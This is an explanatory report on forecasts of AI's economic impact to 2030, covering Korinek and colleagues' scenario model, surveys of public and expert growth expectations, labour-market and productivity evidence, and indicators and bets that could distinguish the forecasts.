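The 2030 gains mean that AI cuts the cost of the work by 26, 36 or 55 percent. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI in 2030 as 4, 12 or 30 percent. That share was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to grow roughly threefold, ninefold or twentyfold in three and a half years.

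The 2030 values are assumptions, but some have a basis in data. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application look like automation, as do about three-quarters when firms connect Claude to their own software. New tasks for workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones from 1947 to 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario continues the later trend. In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks, which would be a sharp break with both periods.

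### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, the task formula gives a gain of about 3 percent in total factor productivity (TFP), but GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. Most of the difference comes from additional capital. When a law firm automates contract reviews, its lawyers can do other work, so the economy gets both that work and the reviews. But the reviews now require chips, data centres and electricity.

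In this scenario the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than without AI. The contribution of capital or labor to output is the change in its logarithm multiplied by its share of income. Capital earns about 42 percent of income on average, so the extra capital adds 0.42 × ln(1.138), or 0.054. Higher total factor productivity (TFP) adds 0.031, and slightly lower employment subtracts 0.005. The total is 0.080, which means output is 8.3 percent higher. The usual rule of multiplying TFP growth by about 1.5 would give less than 5 percent, because it includes ordinary extra investment but not the effect of machines taking over workers' tasks.

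In the model, the capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, and GDP without AI would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030. A 13.8 percent increase in the capital stock is therefore about $16 trillion, nearly all of which has to be built after mid-2026. Yearly investment would have to rise to about 50 percent above the roughly $8 trillion that the model's economy needs without AI. The extreme scenario needs about $65 trillion of extra capital, so yearly investment would have to roughly triple.

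Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply that much capital, but argue that investors around the world fund computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build. The extreme result depends heavily on how much investors respond. If the capital stock grew by 1 percent instead of 3 for each such rise, GDP would rise by 21 percent instead of 32 in the extreme scenario, and by 6.4 percent in the substantial one.

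### The results for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in mental occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
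| Unemployment, mental occupations | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates cover only the last year of the five years to January 2030, and they are much higher than the five-year average because AI's effect builds up over time. If AI had added nothing before 2025, growth over the five years would average about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.7 in the substantial one and 7.9 in the extreme one.

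Wages in the two groups move apart because workers can't easily change occupation. As the economy grows, demand for electricians and nurses rises, but few software engineers can take those jobs quickly. Whether office workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, pay in mental occupations would be 42 percent lower than without AI and only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would hold up but 24 percent would be unemployed.

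In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would without AI. The gain in output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income that mental workers lose, but the model doesn't include a government policy to make that transfer.

### Why research adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so AI raises both by about a third. With that extra spending, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67, which makes little difference over a few years. If spending stayed a third higher permanently, the stock of ideas would be about 10 percent larger, but only after decades.

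The small effect follows from how the model works, so it is poor evidence that AI won't speed up research. New ideas in the model make workers more productive, but they don't make AI better or help it take over more tasks. The five inputs must already include any progress from AI improving AI. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model. Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which automated research leads to a singularity within six years. The two models differ so much mainly because research feeds back into further research much more weakly in this model than in the one by Davidson and colleagues.

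### What the scenarios leave out

The model stops at 2030 mainly because it doesn't include robots that take over physical work. Capable robots would raise growth, but they would also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers move into in the model.

Weak demand can't slow the economy in the model either. In reality, if 12 percent of workers were unemployed, they would spend less, and firms that sold less might lay off more people. The model also leaves out business cycles, financial crises, government responses and the extra demand from data-centre construction. Leaving out demand is a minor problem for the modest scenario but a serious one for the extreme scenario, where unemployment is higher than at the worst point after the 2008 financial crisis.

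Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, published the paper through its own research institute, and some of the paper's inputs come from records of Claude use. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. Outside economists commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions. Anthropic reports that some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the paper's model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

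Scenarios without probabilities are easy to mistake for forecasts. The headline *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about the same figure as the extreme scenario, in which GDP reaches $44.4 trillion. But it leaves out that Jack Clark, who directed Anthropic's project, was talking about singularity-like conditions.

### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario is closest to what people expect. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows four of the tasks, from easiest to hardest.

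| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The other four tasks were monthly bookkeeping, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, and carrying out a scientific study that gets published.

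To turn the answers into the share of all tasks AI affects, the researchers counted how many of the eight tasks a person expected AI to do by 2030:

share of tasks = (number of tasks / 8) × 0.95 × 0.62

The 0.95 is below 1 because people will still do some mental work in person, and 0.62 is the share of workers in mental occupations. The median respondent expected six tasks, which gives 0.44.

Four more questions supplied the other inputs. People estimated how much of the work AI can do would actually be done with it (the median answer was 40 percent), whether AI would work alone (an automation share of 47 percent), how much time it would save (a log gain of 0.44), and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation (about eight months). The job search question takes the place of one about new tasks, and the input for new tasks keeps its value from the substantial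 scenario.

The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results runs from 3 to 19 percent. The 8.6 percent is what the model implies if the respondents' answers about AI are right, since none of them forecast GDP itself.

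Two of the inputs are also doubtful. The question about time savings was about tasks that suit today's AI, but the researchers used the answers as the gain in 2030, which is too low if AI keeps improving. The share of tasks may be much too high. Respondents in mental occupations typically expected AI to be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent of mental work. Using 27 percent would reduce the share of all tasks from 0.44 to about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario, and cut the productivity gain by about 60 percent. People may know their own work better than that of a bookkeeper or a Nobel laureate, but they may also underestimate how much of it AI could do.

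### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 working in the AI industry and 25 on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting competitions. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

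Participants read descriptions of three scenarios for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. The table gives examples from each scenario, the average probability economists assigned to it, and their median growth forecast if it occurs.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Probability | Growth a year, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
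| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robots do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerical worker; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and participants could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its effects. The next table gives each group's median forecasts, averaged over the five years ending on each date. "Overall" means all things considered, without assuming any one scenario.

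| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is slightly above most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are around 2 percent. By five-year averages, it is close to the roughly 2.3 percent in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The economists' forecast for rapid progress assumes robots and AI that surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, but at 3.3 percent it is still lower than the substantial scenario's 3.7 percent. The extreme scenario's 7.9 percent is higher than the typical economist's 90th percentile for rapid progress, 5.5 percent.

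Low adoption doesn't fully explain such cautious forecasts. With rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030. If each use brings a log gain of 0.30, about what trials find today, the task formula gives

0.6 × 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.043

or about 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year over five years. This nearly matches the economists' own forecast for rapid progress, in which TFP growth rises from 1 to 2 percent. But AI that surpasses people at most tasks should save much more per use than today's AI does. The economists must therefore expect either that it won't, or that something else will hold growth back.

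Their written explanations suggest the latter. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues add the risk that rapid progress leads to unrest or large numbers of people leaving the workforce. The blog post *Groupthink* fairly objects that these are different kinds of reasons. A chip shortage limits how much firms can use AI, while an ageing population lowers growth with or without AI. An overall forecast of 2.5 percent therefore shows little about how large an effect the economists expect from AI. The difference between their slow and rapid scenarios, 1.3 percentage points a year, is a better guide.

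### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

The economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because they disagree about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Their disagreement about which scenario will occur explains very little of the difference, even though a quarter of them gave rapid AI progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent.

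This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to raise growth only moderately. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent and the other 20 percent, their average forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If both instead expected growth of 20 percent with rapid progress, the same difference in probabilities would put their forecasts more than two percentage points apart.

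The finding therefore applies to people who think that even very capable AI would have a limited effect on growth. Karger and colleagues are right that the main dispute with these people is about economics. The middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for rapid progress runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a much wider gap than their different probabilities for the scenarios produce.

### How far to trust the survey

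The survey ended in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was among the newest models. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent in November. Participants asked today would probably give rapid progress a higher probability, but the economists' growth forecasts might barely change. If the economists doubled their probability of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent and kept their other views, their expected growth would rise by only about 0.14 points. Participants in a separate February 2026 panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, and Karger and colleagues found little difference in the economic forecasts.

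Critics also object to the scenarios themselves. Participants had to divide their probabilities among three options, none of which described less progress than the slow scenario. *Groupthink* argues that the scenarios are too optimistic and that AI able to write a literature review like a graduate student by 2030 would be moderate progress. This objection is now weaker for software, since METR estimated in February that Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's roughly 12-hour tasks, but it may still be right about robots. Each scenario also combines software and robots, so a participant who expected fast progress in one and slow progress in the other had no good option.

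The wording of the probability question is another problem, because it asked participants to predict which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match for reality. A participant's answer can differ from their own view of AI, for instance if they think experts tend to overrate progress. The economists' 14 percent may therefore partly reflect what they think of experts' judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, misreported the answers to such a question in a related survey and corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

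The sample is small and selective. It includes 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, or 2.5 percent. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of especially well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. The participating economists were also younger, more often European and less published than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between people who agreed to an eight-hour survey and those who didn't. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

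### Later forecasts

In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters gave new forecasts of when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. AI could still have large economic effects much earlier, because these dates are for when it masters the last of these occupations, and it could have taken over most office work 15 years before.

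In a later survey by the institute, about 80 percent of each group thought life at the end of 2030 would look "much like the world of 2026", EconoTimes reported in October. This fits the modest scenario best, though "much like" could also describe a world where the economy grows twice as fast but daily life changes little.

Macroeconomists surveyed by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios don't include such a collapse, which would remove much of the predicted gain. In their substantial scenario, extra capital contributes more to GDP than higher productivity does, so if investors stopped paying for new data centres, growth would fall well short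 of 5.4 percent even if AI kept improving.

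## What economic data show and what would separate the forecasts

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies build data centres and equip them with chips, which counts as output while the construction continues, and people use AI to produce more of other goods and services. Most growth forecasts are about the effect of using AI, but so far the effect of building data centres is much easier to see in the statistics.

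### Output from building AI

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

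Imports, which GDP excludes, account for almost all of the difference. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $750 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $750 million, so GDP rises by $250 million. Furman assumes the same 75 percent import share for the whole boom, which leaves a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or about 0.3 percent.

Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the buildout itself. Seven companies involved in the buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's release, and richer shareholders spend more. Including this effect, Furman estimates a total boost of 0.6 percent of GDP and a 0.3 percentage point reduction in unemployment.

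Other estimates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributes around a third of growth to AI-related developments, or about 0.8 points a year if the economy grows by 2.5 percent. Furman's 0.6 percent built up over a little more than two years, which is less than 0.3 points a year, or about a tenth of growth. Failing to subtract imports could produce much of a gap this large, since the 1.3 percent before subtracting them is almost 0.6 points a year over the same period.

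Other kinds of investment have shrunk during the boom. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on new factories fell 22 percent in a year. AI may be part of the reason. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment in other sectors.

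AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. In Furman's simulation, spending that levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend leaves GDP 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028. If the boom ended and the share price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. The damage could be greater because, as Furman acknowledges in *What If?*, the model tends to produce small responses and represents the financial system poorly.

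None of these estimates include what the data centres will help people produce. Even an imported server can add a lot to American GDP in later years if customers use it well.

### Productivity in the national statistics

If AI helps people produce more, output per hour should rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It grew 2.4 percent over four quarters, so growth in the other three quarters averaged about 1.6 percent a year.

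A single quarter is weak evidence, partly because the figures are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the quarter at 3.6 percent. Its earlier figure for the full year was 2.1 percent, reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI explains the improvement and conclude that it probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far and small, mixed effects on employment, although they expect large and lasting productivity gains. They completed most of their analysis in June, but the newer growth figure of 2.4 percent doesn't contradict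 them, since it is barely above the average since 2019.

Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when earlier investments in reorganisation raise productivity (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The disagreement is partly about what growth would have been without AI. Growth in the latest year was 0.9 points above normal if the normal rate is 1.5 percent, but only 0.1 points above if it is 2.3 percent. That 0.8-point gap is larger than the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's.

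Nobody should expect to see much yet. With the inputs that Korinek and colleagues give for mid-2026, the task formula puts AI's total contribution to total factor productivity at

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, and at 0.38 percent with the higher gain per use of 0.45. Over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, this is about 0.1 percentage points a year, a third of the latest revision to annual productivity growth.

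The labour share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower the share, but so would other forces that were already lowering it long before generative AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could affect some groups strongly without changing the national totals. The best-known evidence of this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from 2021 onward and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

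From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the losses are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

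This change is large for the workers affected but small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have removed only about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, assuming nobody found other work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations, in a sample of firms observed since 2018:

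| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. The data can't distinguish between two interpretations of this result. One is that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The other is that AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

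The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to attribute to that reversal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had reversed.

The national effect may be much smaller than the payroll records suggest. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it was not statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

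Unemployment figures show no sign of a crisis either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Both studies could be right if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other jobs.

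### Danish records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues know which occupations are exposed to AI, but not which firms use it. Danish researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of every employee's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and customer support.

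One study compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, even for daily users, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations weakened in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners, but it doesn't rule out indirect effects. A firm might hire fewer beginners because it expects to use AI later, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects.

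The Danish study also provides little evidence about output. Users of generative AI in the American survey saved about 4 percent of their working time. If firms passed less than half of such a gain on to workers, pay would rise by less than 2 percent, which is too little for the Danish study to detect. Its data also end in December 2024, before agents were widely used.

Newer Danish data do show an effect. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms, relative to its earlier path, was 11 percent lower than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff account for the entire gap. They hired less, especially in occupations exposed to AI, and did not cut wages.

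The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results. Bonin and colleagues have another year of data, include all occupations and compare each firm with its own past growth. That comparison could mislead, because firms that were growing unusually fast may have been more likely to adopt AI, and their growth would probably have slowed anyway. In both studies, the national effect is small. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to adoption.

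### What GDP leaves out

GDP values products at the prices people pay, so it leaves out much of the benefit of free ones. When someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter or plan a garden, the statistics record no purchase. Household use can also move work out of GDP. A family that pays an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return adds $300 to GDP. If the family prepares the return itself with a chatbot, spending on accounting falls by $300, though GDP recovers if the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other clients.

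Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. If a $20 subscription becomes twice as useful at the same price, the real output it provides doubles, but statisticians will record no change unless they measure the improvement. If people spend 0.2 percent of GDP on such subscriptions, missing the improvement would understate that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points, more than the average yearly boost that either Acemoglu or Penn Wharton forecasts.

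The internet is a precedent for gains that GDP can miss. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains for consumers from online shopping and for households from good internet access. Gains like these are a reason not to treat slow GDP growth as proof that a technology is useless. But they don't make a wrong GDP forecast right, because the forecasters predicted official GDP.

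### Interest rates and share prices

Investors have money at stake on future growth, so market prices may contain information about it. The clearest link is with real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save for that time and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Economists usually write this as

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *θ* × growth of consumption

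where *ρ* measures impatience and *θ* how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the real rate rises by 8 points.

Long-term real interest rates would rise a lot only if investors were confident of an explosion in growth. If they were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 15 percent a year in five years, the ten-year real rate would rise by 6 points with *θ* equal to 1. If they gave the jump a 10 percent chance, the rate would rise by only about half a point. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by that much. The AI boom also raises rates, because companies borrow to build data centres and the Federal Reserve reacts to the extra demand. Furman estimates that the boom and the share price gains have raised the Fed's short-term rate by about 0.35 points. Long-term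 real rates can therefore show that investors are not confident of an explosion, but they are little help in telling whether investors put its chance at 5 or 15 percent.

Share prices are harder to interpret. In the simplest formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of payouts. With a payout of $5, a required return of 7 percent and growth of 4 percent, the share is worth 5/0.03, or about $167. If faster economic growth raises both rates by 3 percentage points, the price stays the same. AI companies' shares can also rise because investors expect the companies to take profits from other firms or earn more abroad, neither of which requires faster American growth.

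The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and use the spending to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify it. The spending shows what executives are willing to bet on, not necessarily what they think is most likely. A company may accept a large risk of loss if the possible gain is big enough, or if it fears that a rival will capture that gain first.

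### Why the forecasts can't be told apart yet

In the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, GDP follows almost the same path until 2027, so growth in 2026 is nearly useless for choosing between them, however much they differ by 2030.

Small effects take a very long time to detect in national data. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about 1 percentage point around a known trend, for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over *n* years then has a margin of error of roughly 2/√*n* points, so detecting a boost of *b* points takes about (2/*b*)² years.

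| Boost from AI, points a year | Forecast of that size | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu | about 800 |
| 0.4 | Goldman Sachs, for 2034 | 25 |
| 0.68 | Aghion and Bunel | 9 |
| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs, potential | 2 |
| 13 | Growth of 15 percent | less than 1 |

In practice, nobody knows the trend, which makes detection even harder. National data can show within a few years that a high forecast is wrong, but they can never show that Acemoglu's forecast is right and Penn Wharton's is wrong.

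Goldman Sachs' forecast is hard to test with growth data. The bank expects AI to start raising American growth in 2027, but by only 0.1 percentage points that year. The first full set of figures for 2027, due in early 2028, won't confirm the date because growth data can't distinguish a boost that small from zero or from 0.3 points. The figures could show that the forecast was too low if productivity growth jumped by several points and firms that use AI heavily accounted for most of the jump. The buildout's effect on GDP before 2027 doesn't refute the forecast, which is about the gains from using AI.

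### The bet on 15 percent growth

Some forecasters have agreed in advance on what would prove them wrong. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet they agreed to on X on 15 and 16 August. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against fast growth, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The payments will be adjusted for inflation.

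The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Regaining output lost in a recession therefore doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and reached 105 a year later, it would have grown by almost 17 percent but would be only 5 percent above its earlier peak. The parties use the official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and they count only humans in the population, even if statisticians later include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as a quarter qualifies, or in early 2034 if none has. If a first estimate falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate.

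The odds are 4 to 1, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 60/(60 + 240), or 20 percent. One side thinks the chance is above 20 percent and the other thinks it is below, so the figure isn't either side's forecast. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen may need better odds than their beliefs suggest, because money is worth less to people who have become much richer.

If they win, U.S. growth will have been far above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. The result would not show that the growth could last or that automated research caused it. The terms don't even require AI to be the cause.

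A win for Moll and Ho would prove less, because they would win even if growth of 14 percent a year from 2028 to 2033 more than doubled output per person, or if explosive growth began in 2034. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues might not be enough for the fast-growth side to win by January 2030. In that scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in the preceding year, or about 14.8 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent. The parties would then have to wait for the third estimate, and the fast-growth side would narrowly miss the threshold.

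*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet with a higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043. He also wins if world energy consumption does so, which would account for a physical expansion that the GDP statistics had missed.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Several measures together are more informative than GDP alone. The thresholds for early 2030 in this table are halfway between the results or assumptions of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. For the labour share, the thresholds apply the scenarios' declines to the latest official figure, because the model's measure starts from a higher level.

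| Measure | Latest | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.6% (output of nonfarm businesses) | under 4% | 4–10% | over 10% |
| Labour share | 52.7% | over 50% | 43–50% | under 43% |
| Unemployment in mental occupations | – | under 4% | 4–11% | over 11% |
| Time saved when people use AI | 26% | under 31% | 31–45% | over 45% |
| Yearly investment compared with no AI | – | less than 25% higher | 25–125% higher | more than 125% higher |

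The estimate of time saved comes from a survey of workers and could change well before GDP does. The same survey also measures the share of working hours in which people use AI, which was 6.3 percent in spring 2026. A share above 15 percent by the end of 2028 would show that adoption was speeding up, since steady growth of 28 percent a year would bring it to less than 12 percent by then.

Investment is a useful indicator because the larger scenarios require so much of it. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. The substantial scenario requires roughly $4 trillion of extra investment a year. GDP cannot reach that scenario's figure by 2030 unless spending rises far above the projection or other firms also start investing heavily.

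Unemployment above 4 percent in mental occupations wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, because an ordinary recession could also push the rate that high. But recessions usually hit construction and factory work hard. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, office workers do worse while wages rise for electricians, nurses and others whose work AI can't do. Losses for office workers alongside rising wages for these other workers would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a rise in unemployment alone.

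The employment gap for young workers would reach about 28 percent by June 2028 if it kept growing at the past year's pace. Fortune (2026) reports faster growth of about half a percentage point a month, which would bring the gap to about 31 percent. Whether the gap spreads to experienced workers matters more, because they are a far larger part of the workforce and substitution on the scale of the extreme scenario is impossible without them. An employment gap of 5 percent or more among workers in their thirties, together with more dismissals, would be a clear change from today's pattern.

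The lowest forecasts are easier to test through their inputs than through GDP. Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of the economy's work within ten years, and Americans already use it in a larger share of their working hours. The measures differ because AI doesn't necessarily do an hour's work when someone uses it for an hour. But if AI use reached 15 percent of hours and trials still found savings of around a quarter, his estimate of how much work AI affects would be too low, whatever had happened to GDP.

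The forecast growth of 15 to 30 percent would require changes far beyond office work, but American manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year. If such growth is to begin in the early 2030s, factories, construction and power supply should show rapid gains by about 2030, because these industries have to build the machines that the growth depends on.

Slow growth by 2030 could mean either that AI fell short or that the economy failed to absorb it, and tests of AI's abilities can help to distinguish the two. If the best models complete more than 90 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by 2028, up from 41 percent now, and growth is still below 3 percent in 2030, the economists who stress bottlenecks and slow adoption will have the better case. If scores stall near 50 percent, slow growth will provide little evidence about bottlenecks, because AI will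 still lack the abilities that the larger forecasts assume.
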